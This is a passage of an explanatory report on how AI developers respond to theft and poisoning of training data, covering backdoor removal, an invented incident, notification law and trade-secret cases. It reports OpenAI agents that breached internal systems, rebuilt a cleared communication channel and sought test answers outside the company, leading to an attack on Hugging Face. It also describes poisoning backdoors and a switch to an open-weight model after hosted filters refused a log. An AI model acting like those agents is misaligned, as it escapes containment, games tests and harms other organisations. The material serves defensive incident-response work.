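The developer should restore the last version signed before the earliest plausible date of the intrusion. In the Mercor case, a customer that relied on the first reported date, 27 March, might have restored a version from the 26th, two days after the intruder arrived. The developer should keep the altered copy in separate storage, because tracing tools need the exact data the model was trained on and the changes may show what the intruder wanted.

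The developer then has to find every model trained since that date. This is easy if each training run recorded which manifest it used. The search has to include models trained on an affected model's answers, and any filters or graders trained on the altered data. For this reason, the NSA and its partners advise tracking the training data of a model's ancestors.

The simplest repair is to go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training. If only the fine-tuning data changed, the developer can return to the pre-trained model and repeat the fine-tuning, which is a small part of the total cost. If the intruder altered the pre-training data, how much training a checkpoint saves depends on when the program first read an altered shard. Suppose a 60-day run reads 1,000 shards in random order. With one altered shard, the last clean checkpoint will on average be about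 halfway through the run. With 20 altered shards, the program will typically reach the first one around the third day, so the developer might as well start again. The training program has to log the order in which it reads the shards so that the developer can tell which checkpoints are clean.

Continuing to train on clean data takes less compute, but the results are unpredictable. Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching models for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor faded quickly at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps than another that had at first faded more slowly.

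Retraining from scratch works if the developer removes all the poison, which is possible when the manifest shows which files changed. It may not work if the tampering happened before the manifest was made and the developer has found only some of the altered examples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that the remaining poison puts the backdoor into the new model. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, when attackers had manipulated 1% of the training data, retraining without the known poison failed to remove the harm even when developers had identified 80% of the manipulated data. The Souly figures suggest a reason, since if an intruder planted 2,000 documents and investigators found 80% of them, 400 would remain, which is more than the 250 that were enough in those experiments.

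Unlearning means adjusting a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. It would save the cost of retraining, but *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, June 2024) found that practical methods that work in other settings failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning. The version revised in January 2026 still concludes that the methods are not "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining.

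Unlearning may, however, do better than retraining when investigators have found only part of the poison, because retraining teaches the model the rest again. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights most important to the examples the model should forget, could remove one simple image backdoor when the developers knew only 10% of the poison. Schoepf and Foster improved the method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But the evidence for this method comes from a narrow set of backdoors, and Pawelczyk's team tested a wider range of attacks.

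For a model that many people use, it is safer to discard everything from the compromised source and retrain than to try to separate good examples from bad. If an intruder had access to a supplier's platform for six days, the developer would drop all tasks on it during that time, even if only a few look suspicious. Replacing the whole spreadsheet set would cost $1.6 million, which may be less than the cost of retraining again after someone finds another altered task.

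The developer should test the repaired model on the input that caused the complaint and on other triggers and behaviours. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that narrow tests of unlearning create false confidence. A model that no longer reacts to one phrase may still react to another that the same intruder planted.

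## Responding to a theft: the first hours to the first weeks

A team responding to a theft declares an incident, preserves the evidence, shuts the intruder out, works out what the intruder took, limits the lasting damage and reviews its performance. These steps overlap because responders are still learning about the theft while they try to stop it. Unlike most incidents that security teams practise for, a theft does not stop any service from working.

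In this invented case, a data supplier phones an AI developer at 18:40 on a Friday. At 09:00 the previous Tuesday, an altered software library on one of the supplier's machines sent an outsider the keys to the supplier's cloud storage. The supplier has only just found out and doesn't know whether anyone has used the keys. The storage holds drafts of the developer's 2,000 spreadsheet tasks, the instructions to the experts who wrote them, and a 300-question safety test that checks whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The infected machine also held the supplier's key for uploading finished tasks to the developer.

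### Declaring an incident

In the invented case, the engineer on call declares an incident at 18:55 without waiting for the supplier to check its logs. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guide, also numbered SP 800-61 Rev. 3, supports this decision. It defines an incident to include an event that puts information in imminent danger, even if nobody has yet shown any harm. One of its examples, in which an attacker obtains administrators' credentials at an online software provider and so endangers its customers' data, is very similar to the invented case.

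The developer then has to decide how serious the theft is. Nelson and colleagues suggest weighing factors such as the importance of the affected system, the effects on operations and data, and how easily the organisation can recover. The last two matter most when data is stolen. The theft of every safety test a company owns would count as minor on a scale based mainly on outages, so a developer can define its severity levels by kind of data instead.

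| Level | What the intruder could open or change | Whom to call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety tests or user conversations; any data that a current training run reads, if the intruder could change it | Incident lead, dataset owner, lawyer and an executive, at any hour |
| 2 | Secret test sets, expert-written tasks, ratings, licensed works, the dataset inventory | Incident lead and dataset owner, at any hour; lawyer the next morning |
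| 3 | Web text and other data that is mostly public | Incident lead and dataset owner, the same day |

The level should depend on the most sensitive data the stolen access could open, and should be lowered only when the logs rule out access to that data. In the invented case, the engineer looks up the supplier in the inventory, finds the spreadsheet tasks and chooses level 2. Ten minutes later she finds the safety test, which another team had ordered, and raises the level to 1.

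Guides differ on who should make these decisions. In the sample table of duties in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide, an AI engineer declares the incident and an incident commander is accountable for the decision. The table has no role for the data owner. Nelson and colleagues do give data owners a role in the response, because owners know which assets matter most. A sensible rule would let anyone on call declare an incident without asking permission, but require the incident lead and the dataset's owner to agree before lowering its level or closing it.

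Some declarations will be false alarms. If a developer has ten a year about its most valuable datasets, and four people spend three hours on each, it loses 120 hours of work. That is a small amount of time to spend protecting a set of tasks that cost $1.6 million.

A supplier also has to be able to reach the developer. Nelson and colleagues recommend giving outsiders a way to report incidents and taking their reports seriously. Without one, warnings can be hard to deliver, as Anthropic found when it tried to reach one of the organisations its models had broken into. The phone number in a supplier's contract should lead to the engineer on call, not to an account manager who works only office hours.

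### Preserving the evidence

When the developer calls back at 19:10, one of the supplier's engineers is about to wipe the infected machine and reinstall its software. That would remove the altered library but also destroy the best record of which keys the machine held. The developer asks the supplier to disconnect the machine from the network and leave it switched on, since its memory may contain keys and commands that its disk does not. The supplier copies the memory first, then the disk.

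Logs need to be saved just as quickly, because most systems delete them on a schedule. The supplier keeps its storage logs for seven days, so it would start deleting Tuesday's entries the following Tuesday. It suspends deletion and sends the developer a copy of the logs. The developer also suspends deletion of its own logs and of the oldest backup of the tasks, which it may need as a clean version for comparison.

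Other companies hold some of the evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed its July intrusion from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs, according to its later report, quoted in skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. If the intruder seems to have used a service, the developer should therefore ask that service to preserve its records, even before knowing whether the records will be needed.

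Investigators should also keep a chain of custody, a record of the hash of each copy they make, who has held it and when. Nelson and colleagues accept that organisations may skip the formal version for many incidents, since most malware infections never lead to a prosecution. But theft of training data may lead to a lawsuit against a rival a year later, and nobody can create a chain of custody in retrospect, so developers should start one in the first hour. They should also log their own decisions, and only the response team should be able to read that log.

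The team should not discuss any of this in the company's usual chat program. The start-up that broke into Anthropic's network in October 2026 gained access to staff messages, and an intruder with the same access could follow the response as it happened. The team in the invented case uses phones and a set of accounts that the company keeps for emergencies.

### Shutting the intruder out

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, which means stopping the intruder from taking or changing anything more. This is good advice for a machine, because cleaning it changes its contents. It is too cautious for a stolen storage key, because revoking the key does not affect the log that records its use. The developer revokes the supplier's upload key at 19:12, before anyone has made forensic copies. The supplier locks its logs against deletion, in case the intruder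 responds by trying to erase them, and revokes its storage keys at 19:30.

A delay in responding does more harm when the intruder still has more data to copy. An extra hour could make a large difference for a licensed archive of many terabytes, but not for 2,000 written tasks that the intruder could already have copied. If the stolen access lets the intruder change data as well as read it, every minute matters, whatever the size of the dataset.

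Closing an intruder's access routes one at a time may not work. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the agent inside Hugging Face's network rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. Responders can avoid this by listing every credential the intruder could have collected and revoking them all within a few minutes, but the intruder still has access while they make the list. The best compromise is usually to cut off the most valuable data immediately and the remaining routes together a few hours later. Revoking a key may not end sessions the intruder has already opened with it, so responders have to end those separately.

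Hugging Face also replaced credentials that it had no specific reason to think the agent had touched, which turned out to be useful. On 20 July OpenAI asked the company to revoke some Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI had found during its own investigation, and learned that they no longer worked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). This also independently checked Hugging Face's list, which had missed none of the credentials OpenAI found.

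Responders sometimes prefer to watch an intruder before shutting it out, to learn who it is and what it wants. Nelson and colleagues describe redirecting an attacker to an isolated environment for this purpose. They warn that the attacker may gain more access or reach other systems during the delay, and they want the legal department to discuss the plan first. With training data, watching makes sense only if the intruder can no longer reach anything real. A developer could then leave a decoy dataset full of canary records in the isolated environment and see where the records turn up. In the invented case, the intruder could still be reading the safety test, so the team decides within a minute to shut it out.

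The developer also has to decide which jobs to stop. The supplier delivered 40 new tasks on Wednesday, and a small fine-tuning job has been reading them. Since the intruder might have used the upload key to send altered tasks, the developer pauses that job at 19:20. The main training run continues because it does not use the supplier's data. If it had read suspect data, the developer could have paused it, or saved a checkpoint and continued with only the shards that match the signed manifest. A 12-hour pause would lengthen a 60-day run by only 0.8%.

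Emergency measures tend to stay in place after the emergency ends. Nelson and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how long each one should last, from a workaround that staff must remove within hours to a permanent fix. The team assigns an owner to its ban on the supplier's uploads and sets a deadline of Monday at noon to lift or renew it.

### Working out what the intruder took

Investigators then scope the incident by establishing which data the intruder read, copied or changed, and how certain they are. They put each copy of each dataset into one of four categories.

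| Category | Evidence | How to treat the data |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | The log shows the files going to an outside address, or a leaked sample matches | Lost |
| Read | The intruder opened the files, but nothing shows whether they left the network | Lost, unless later evidence shows otherwise |
| Reachable | The intruder's access could open the files, and no complete log shows whether it did | Unknown; prepare for loss |
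| Excluded | The intruder's access could not open the files, or complete logs for the whole period show that it did not | Safe, with the reason written down |

Companies are tempted to leave out the third category. A company can truthfully say "We found no evidence of access" whether its logs are perfect or it has none. Short gaps in the logs matter too, because ten minutes is long enough to copy the ten million user conversations in the earlier example. Each dataset should get the worst category assigned to any of its copies.

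To fill in the categories, investigators start with the credentials they know the intruder had. They look up what each could open and search the logs for its use, from the earliest time it could have been stolen until it stopped working. Some of the files it opened will contain more credentials. Investigators add these to the list and repeat the search until they find no new ones. The inventory makes this much faster, which is why Nelson and colleagues recommend keeping one.

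They also warn that responders who look only at the systems they know the attacker targeted may underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere. In the invented case, the search reaches a system that nobody had mentioned on the phone. The infected machine had a saved login for the labelling tool, where the supplier's reviewers check the tasks. By 14:00 on Saturday, the team has this list:

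| Data | What the records show | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Task drafts in the supplier's storage | At 02:14 on Wednesday, 1,300 of the 2,000 went in full to an unfamiliar address | 1,300 copied, 700 excluded |
| Instructions to the experts | The infected machine opened them; nobody logged its outgoing traffic | Read |
| Safety test | The same key could open it, but the supplier never turned on read logs for that folder | Reachable |
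| Tasks in the labelling tool | The saved login could open all 2,000; the tool keeps no read logs | Reachable |
| Developer's master copy | The upload key could add files but not read or replace them; the only upload matches the supplier's delivery record | Excluded |

The 700 draft tasks that look safe in the storage log are also in the labelling tool, so the developer has to treat them as possibly stolen too.

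### Hugging Face's 17,600 actions

An automated intruder can leave more records than people can read. Hugging Face's later report covers about 17,600 of the agent's actions, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July (UTC), an average of one every 22 seconds. Reviewing each action for one minute would take a person 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. The number of actions is also a poor guide to how much data the agent took. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the report, as saying the agent was mapping out what it could do.

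The company gave the log to its own AI agents, which reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated actions with real effects from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours, compared with days for the usual methods.

Hugging Face first sent the log to leading models through their makers' paid services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says the report names the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching another company. Hugging Face advises others to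 choose and test such a model before they need it.

A model can also misread a log, and an intruder can plant text in the log to mislead the model. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that AI tools for forensic analysis can become targets and suggests running them in isolated environments. People should read every cluster of actions that touched stored data, and every piece of evidence that moves a dataset into the "excluded" category, because checking only a random sample of the results could miss a theft. Hugging Face, for example, grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. If reviewers checked a random 300 of them and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, but that would still allow about 60 mistakes, one of which could be a missed dataset theft.

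The findings also changed during the investigation. On 16 July Hugging Face did not yet know whether the agent had reached customers' data. Its later report, which Schneier quotes, narrowed the affected customer content to the five datasets connected with hacking tests, and added that the agent had read records about users' search queries. The company found no bulk copying from its databases on the machines it examined. But *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that no data left. By the categories above, the five datasets are at least "read". Any data that the intruder's credentials could open through machines without complete logs is "reachable".

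### Damage that no backup can undo

Some losses get worse during the investigation, and working credentials in the stolen data are the most urgent of these because thieves may try them within seconds. In the invented case, the team runs a credential scanner over its own copy of the drafts at 21:30 on Friday, before it has finished scoping the theft. It finds two working passwords that a contractor had pasted into a task, both for one of the developer's practice databases, and cancels them by 21:45.

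A developer should take more time to decide how to respond when a test set is stolen. The theft does not affect the scores of models whose training ended before it. The developer can't rely on the scores of later models if their makers might have had the questions. This includes its own models, since a leaked test may end up in the web pages it collects. The developer should stop using the test for new claims and commission a replacement. Running both tests on several older models shows how much harder or easier the new one is, so that old and new scores can be compared.

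If the thief took only part of a test, the rest may still be usable. Suppose complete logs show that the intruder opened 120 of the 300 safety questions. The developer could keep using the other 180, but scores would be less precise. For a model that gets half the answers right, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) would rise from 2.9 to 3.7 percentage points. The developer could also use the stolen questions to check whether a model was trained on them. A model that does much better on them than on the other 180 probably was. The developer should first check that older models scored about equally on both groups, and should allow for chance, which can produce a gap of up to about 12 points with these numbers.

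At Hugging Face the thieves were the models taking the test, so their scores from that run could say nothing about their skill.

If a safety test may have been stolen, the developer has to warn others who rely on it, such as government testers or other AI companies that use the same questions, because a pass may no longer mean that a model is safe. The developer should send the warning privately and include the test's name, its version and the date of the theft, but none of the questions. In the invented case, nobody knows whether the intruder opened the test. The team still sends the warning on Saturday afternoon, describing the test as "possibly stolen", because a needless warning does the recipients little harm. It also starts monitoring its own chatbot for the test questions, since their appearance may show that the test is circulating. The developer should do the same monitoring if the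 stolen data includes ratings that reveal where a model starts to refuse requests.

### Deciding on an extortion demand

On Sunday at 20:00, the team receives an email demanding $2 million for deleting "all your training data". The demand is weak evidence of what the sender has, so the team replies by asking for two files by name, one from the 1,300 copied drafts and one from the safety test. If the sender produces the safety-test file and its hash matches the signed list, the team changes the test's status from "reachable" to "copied". If the sender cannot produce it, the status stays "reachable", because somebody else may have taken the test.

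Paying for stolen data is a different bargain from paying after ransomware has locked a company's files. A victim of ransomware can test whether the key it buys unlocks the files. Someone who pays for deletion gets only a promise, and no test can show that the thief has kept no copy. On money alone, paying makes sense only if

(q − r) × H > P

where q is the chance that the thief publishes or sells the data if the developer refuses, r is the chance that this happens even if it pays, H is the harm that would follow, and P is the price. If refusing means an 80% chance of publication, paying a 50% chance, and the harm is $1.6 million, paying is worth at most $480,000. The weak point is r. A thief who sells quietly to a competitor after taking the money may never be found out, so developers will tend to set r too low.

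The formula also leaves out that paying rewards the thief and may attract others. A developer should normally refuse to pay for tasks, test sets or web text, and spend the money on replacements. The choice is harder when the data includes users' conversations, because other people would suffer the harm. But the thief's promise is no more reliable then, and warning those users early will probably protect them better than paying would. An executive should make this decision with a lawyer, who must also check whether the payment would be legal, and the company should agree on its default answer before any demand arrives. In the invented case, the executive refuses on Monday morning. The developer had assumed since Saturday that the tasks were compromised, so the demand changes none of its plans.

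### Closing, reviewing and rehearsing

OpenAI closed an incident too early in July 2026. Its agents had compromised Artifactory, a service that stores software packages, and overloaded it until it failed. The company cleared a message board that the agents used to communicate, fixed the flaw by 6 July and resumed training. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the agents recreated the message board two days later by a completely different mechanism and began to coordinate more aggressively. They then used Artifactory's internet access to look for answers to their tests outside the company, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had fixed the flaw, but the agents still had the same goal and other ways to reach it.

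Before closing the incident, the incident lead should know what the intruder wanted and how else they could get it. The lead should also confirm that every credential on the list has stopped working and every dataset has a category. "Reachable" is an acceptable final category if the logs will never exist, as long as the developer has acted on it. Heightened monitoring should continue for weeks after closing, because intruders can go unnoticed for that long.

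The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a review within one to two weeks of resolution, focused on weaknesses in the system rather than blame. Nelson and colleagues add that recovery now often takes weeks or months, and that staff should share lessons as soon as they find them. Hugging Face did this, changing its alerts while it was still working out whether the agent had reached customers' data. A later review is still necessary because early accounts can be too flattering. In July, Hugging Face credited its detection to software that had connected several warnings. According to noze, the later report found that the warnings had not been connected during the attack because the system had not rated them as serious enough.

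Companies should also rehearse their response. The Coalition recommends doing so quarterly, and Nelson and colleagues include suppliers in the exercises. A rehearsal for data theft can be short. For example, on a Friday evening, the incident lead picks one supplier's access key at random and times how long the engineer on call takes to list every dataset the key opens, revoke the key and get the supplier's read log. The list should take minutes if the inventory is accurate. If the supplier needs until Tuesday to find its log, the contract may need a deadline for providing it. The team can also check whether the models it plans to use accept an old attack log, since a hosted service that accepted one last year may refuse it now.

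### What the published guides leave out

The procedure above borrows from general guides that contain little about training data. Nelson and colleagues wrote for organisations of every kind and deliberately left out detailed instructions because techniques change too quickly for a fixed document. The Coalition for Secure AI covers AI systems but concentrates on attacks against running models, such as hidden instructions in the text a chatbot reads. It lists data theft as one type of incident, giving the example of hackers obtaining medical records used to train a model.

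| Decision | Nelson and colleagues | Coalition for Secure AI | What a developer has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Importance, effect on data, ease of recovery | Affected users and data, business effect | Levels for kinds of dataset |
| Evidence | Keep it according to policy and the chance of prosecution | Copy it before containment, including model weights | A stop on the deletion of read logs and old dataset versions |
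| Scope | Check other likely targets; keep data inventories | Check storage logs for volume, times and addresses | A rule for data without read logs |
| Recovery | Restore clean backups, replace passwords | Retrain if the breach involved training data | Replacement of stolen tests; warnings about safety tests |
| Extortion | No step | No step | The whole decision |

The Coalition's advice on retraining shows why theft and tampering need separate plans. Retraining can help if an intruder altered the data, but if the intruder only copied it, retraining doesn't make the stolen copy any less useful.

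Its guide also lists a procedure for stolen models and data as an example, but none of the six procedures it sets out in full covers stolen training data. The closest deals with stolen cloud credentials, as in the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, where an intruder took the personal data of more than 106 million people. Under that procedure, responders isolate the machine and disable the keys, then later check the storage logs to see what data left. It doesn't include the forensic copy that the guide recommends elsewhere. The procedure for poisoned training data ends once a person has confirmed that poisoning is likely, and doesn't cover repair.

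State of AI's *The AI Incident Response Playbook* considers these two guides alongside a third, the GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0, which the software-security organisation OWASP published in July 2025. It argues that none of the three suits a company of 200 to 500 people without its own response team. A data supplier may well be such a company, and the supplier in the invented case was about to wipe the most important machine half an hour after its first phone call. A developer can reduce that risk by writing instructions for the first hour into the contract and paying for a forensics firm that the supplier can call at night.

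## Notification, legal remedies and sharing information

A developer may have a legal duty to report a theft before responders have worked out what the intruder took. Most notification laws are meant to protect people and investors, so they may not cover the theft of expert-written tasks worth millions, but several can apply if the intruder took even a few chat logs.

### Whom to notify, and by when

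Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), breaches include unauthorised access to personal data, as well as its unauthorised disclosure or alteration, so the rules cover tampering as well as theft. Article 33 requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The controller can send details in stages, so it can't delay notification because it is still working out the extent of the breach. A supplier that only handles the data on the controller's behalf has no fixed deadline but must tell the controller without undue delay.

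The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, considers a controller aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The Board allows a short investigation first. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so a developer should check the current text when it writes its response plan.

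Under Article 34 of the GDPR, the controller must also tell the affected people without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. Stolen user conversations will often pose that risk, because people type in health details and passwords. A stolen list of the contractors who worked on a set of spreadsheet tasks probably will not. If the stolen files were encrypted and the thief has no key, the controller does not have to notify people individually.

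In the United States, every state has its own breach law. Most apply only when a name appears with certain other details, such as a social security number or a bank account and its access code. California also includes medical information, and an email address with a password that opens an online account, so the law can cover a chat log that contains pasted passwords. Since January 2026, companies have had 30 days from discovery to tell affected Californians, with extra time if needed to establish the scope of the breach. New York also allows 30 days, but it counts unauthorised access to data as a breach, whereas California requires acquisition. If investigators can only class a dataset as "read", the breach may therefore be reportable in New York, while whether it must be reported in California is arguable.

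Mercor's letters to its experts show how much delay the exception for scoping can allow. Mercor sent them on 25 June, 87 days after the intruder's last day in its systems. Whether that was too late depends on when Mercor knew whose data was affected, which it has not said. The plaintiffs' law firm Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe complained in *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026) that Mercor had not reported the attack to state attorneys general. That complaint carries little weight, because the firm was looking for clients and published it on 9 April, only ten days after the intruder's last day.

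Companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. Losing one test set would rarely be material to a large company, but losing a supplier relationship or facing a copyright claim because of a leaked inventory might be.

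Contracts often set the shortest deadlines for notification and require it for the widest range of incidents. A publisher that licenses its archive may require notice of any suspected copying, even if the files contain no personal data. If the developer stores conversations from a business customer's employees, that customer may need notice quickly to meet its own 72-hour deadline.

The table applies these rules to the invented case, in which the supplier phoned on Friday at 18:40 and by Saturday at 14:00 it was clear from the logs that an outsider had copied 1,300 draft tasks. In this example, some of the contractors named in the drafts live in Germany, the tasks include charts licensed from a publisher, and the developer reports to the SEC.

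| Duty | Start of the period | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier tells the developer within 24 hours of suspicion, by contract | Friday, just before 18:40 | Saturday evening; the phone call met it |
| Developer tells the publisher within 48 hours of suspicion, by contract | Friday, 18:40 | Sunday, 18:40 |
| Developer notifies the German authority under Article 33 | Saturday, 14:00 at the latest | Tuesday, 14:00 |
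| Developer files a report with the SEC | Wednesday, if executives decide then that the theft is material | The following Tuesday |
| Supplier tells Californian contractors, if the infected machine also held their tax forms | Friday, when the supplier discovers the breach | The Sunday 30 days later |

A cautious developer would count the 72 hours from the phone call and notify the authority by Monday at 18:40, because it can correct an early notice but will struggle to justify a late one. The publisher's deadline falls on a Sunday, so somebody has to look through the licence contracts on the first evening. Recording each contract's notice period in the inventory would make that search unnecessary.

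### AI safety laws and stolen datasets

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It does not mention training data, so someone could steal a 300-question weapons safety test without creating a duty to report.

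New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its definition of an incident also includes model weights but not training data. Both laws apply only to companies that develop the largest models, so a data supplier has no duty under either.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days if their model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of its weights. Theft of training data probably would not count, because it leaves the model itself unaffected, but altering the data to put a backdoor into the model plausibly could. The code's measures against insiders also include checking training data for signs of tampering.

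This gap exists because these rules target deaths and large-scale damage, while the theft of spreadsheet tasks mostly costs their owner money. That reasoning does not apply to safety tests, or to ratings that reveal where a model starts to refuse questions about weapons. Regulators rely on such tests to judge whether a model is dangerous, and under the present definitions they may never learn that one has leaked. Altered data can lead to a reportable incident under all three sets of rules, but usually only after the model has done harm.

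### What makes a dataset a trade secret

A developer that wants compensation usually has to sue under trade secret law. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. EU law has a similar test.

Reasonable measures do not have to be perfect. A court would look at whether the developer restricted access to people who needed it, had contractors sign confidentiality agreements, and marked its documents as confidential. The inventory and the read logs help prove that the measures were reasonable, while careless sharing makes this harder to prove. If a rival had copied the instructions that Scale AI kept in Google Docs open to anyone with the link, the rival's lawyers would have argued that Scale had never treated them as secret.

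Scraped data is harder to protect as a trade secret. Anyone can read the individual pages, so the developer has to argue that the secret lies in how it selected and cleaned them. *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) offers some support for this argument. The defendants had used a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a rival's public website, and a US appeals court held that copying in bulk could be improper even though the public could look up single quotes. A developer should cite this case with care, because the sites it scraped could use the same ruling against it.

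Suing can also harm such a developer more than the theft did. Courts expect a plaintiff to identify its secret in detail, and the defendant can demand documents that show where the data came from. A judge can restrict who sees those documents, but they would contain the same sort of source list that embarrassed Suno. The defendant may also argue that a company that took the data improperly does not deserve the court's help. For web text, a developer may do better to improve its security and not sue. Suing over expert-written tasks carries much less of this risk, as long as the supplier's contractors did not copy them from somebody else.

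If the claim succeeds, a US court can forbid the defendant to use the secret and award damages, or up to three times that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. In extraordinary cases it can order officers to seize the stolen copy without warning the defendant. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it with reasonable care. The three years may therefore start with an alarm that staff dismissed.

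### What courts have done so far

Scale AI sued Mercor in San Francisco in September 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), Scale accused Eugene Ling, its former head of engagement management, of copying more than a hundred customer strategy documents and other confidential files to his personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor. It also alleged that he approached one of its largest customers on Mercor's behalf before he left Scale. The suit concerns business plans, not training data, but an employee could copy datasets to a personal drive just as easily.

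Mercor replied that it had no interest in Scale's secrets and had never opened the drive, and offered to have Ling destroy the files. Scale's spokesperson objected in Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) that this "would be destroying key evidence". Scale was right to refuse, and a developer in its position should ask for a neutral expert to copy and hash the drive before anyone deletes anything, because the file dates and sharing settings may show who opened the files. Gizmodo reports that Scale asked the court for damages, legal fees, the return of the documents and an order barring Mercor from using them. The current status of the case is unclear. In May 2026, the page for Law360's *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025) still listed only coverage from the week of the filing, which suggests there had been no major ruling by then, though the companies could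 have settled quietly.

A second dispute shows that evidence of employees taking files proves little by itself. xAI alleged that two engineers had copied source code and other material around the time they accepted offers from OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden's law firm analysis, *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, explains that under California law merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation, and neither is the likelihood that a new employee will use it. The judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received or used anything. She dismissed it again in June, without permission to amend. She found that asking a candidate about past work is a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

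xAI's early success against one engineer, Xuechen Li, had weakened its case against OpenAI. It obtained a temporary order that kept him from working there until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Since he never started, xAI could not argue that OpenAI had used what he took. Beck Reed Riden warns lawyers about this conflict. A developer should nevertheless ask for such an order if an employee has left with a safety test or users' conversations, because stopping the data from spreading matters more than a later claim for damages.

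Prosecutors do not have to show that a rival used the secret. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, moved confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from May 2022, while planning a start-up in China. The files described chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer, not training data. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. His order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, held that the evidence could not show that Ding knew or intended when he copied the files that doing so would benefit the Chinese government.

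The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Linwei Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The recommended range was zero to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). That is little compared with what Google lost, so a developer should not expect a prosecution to compensate it.

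Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see many of the documents, but the jury was not persuaded, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Documents can therefore remain trade secrets even when many people in a large company can see them, though a developer would be unwise to rely on one verdict. Infobae also reports that only 105 of about 14,000 pages contained trade secrets. A developer that reports a theft can help prosecutors by identifying the few files whose value it can explain to a jury.

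MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the US State Department has sanctioned his business network. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Governments can impose sanctions without a trial, so sanctions are one of the few measures available against a company that US courts cannot reach. Victims cannot demand them, however, and they do not recover the stolen files.

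### The contractors' suits against Mercor

People whose details a supplier stores can also sue it. Contractors filed several class actions against Mercor in California on 1 April 2026, the day after it confirmed the attack. HR Dive counted at least four in the same federal court that month. SC Media summarises one complaint, which accuses Mercor of negligence, breach of an implied contract, invasion of privacy, unjust enrichment and unfair competition.

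Some claims against Mercor go beyond the theft. PYMNTS reports allegations that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, trained AI models on recorded job interviews, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor calls the claims speculative. The allegation about ownership should concern its customers most because, if it is true, they may not have had the right to use data they have already used. A developer should keep the supplier's written assurances about ownership with its inventory so its lawyers can find them quickly.

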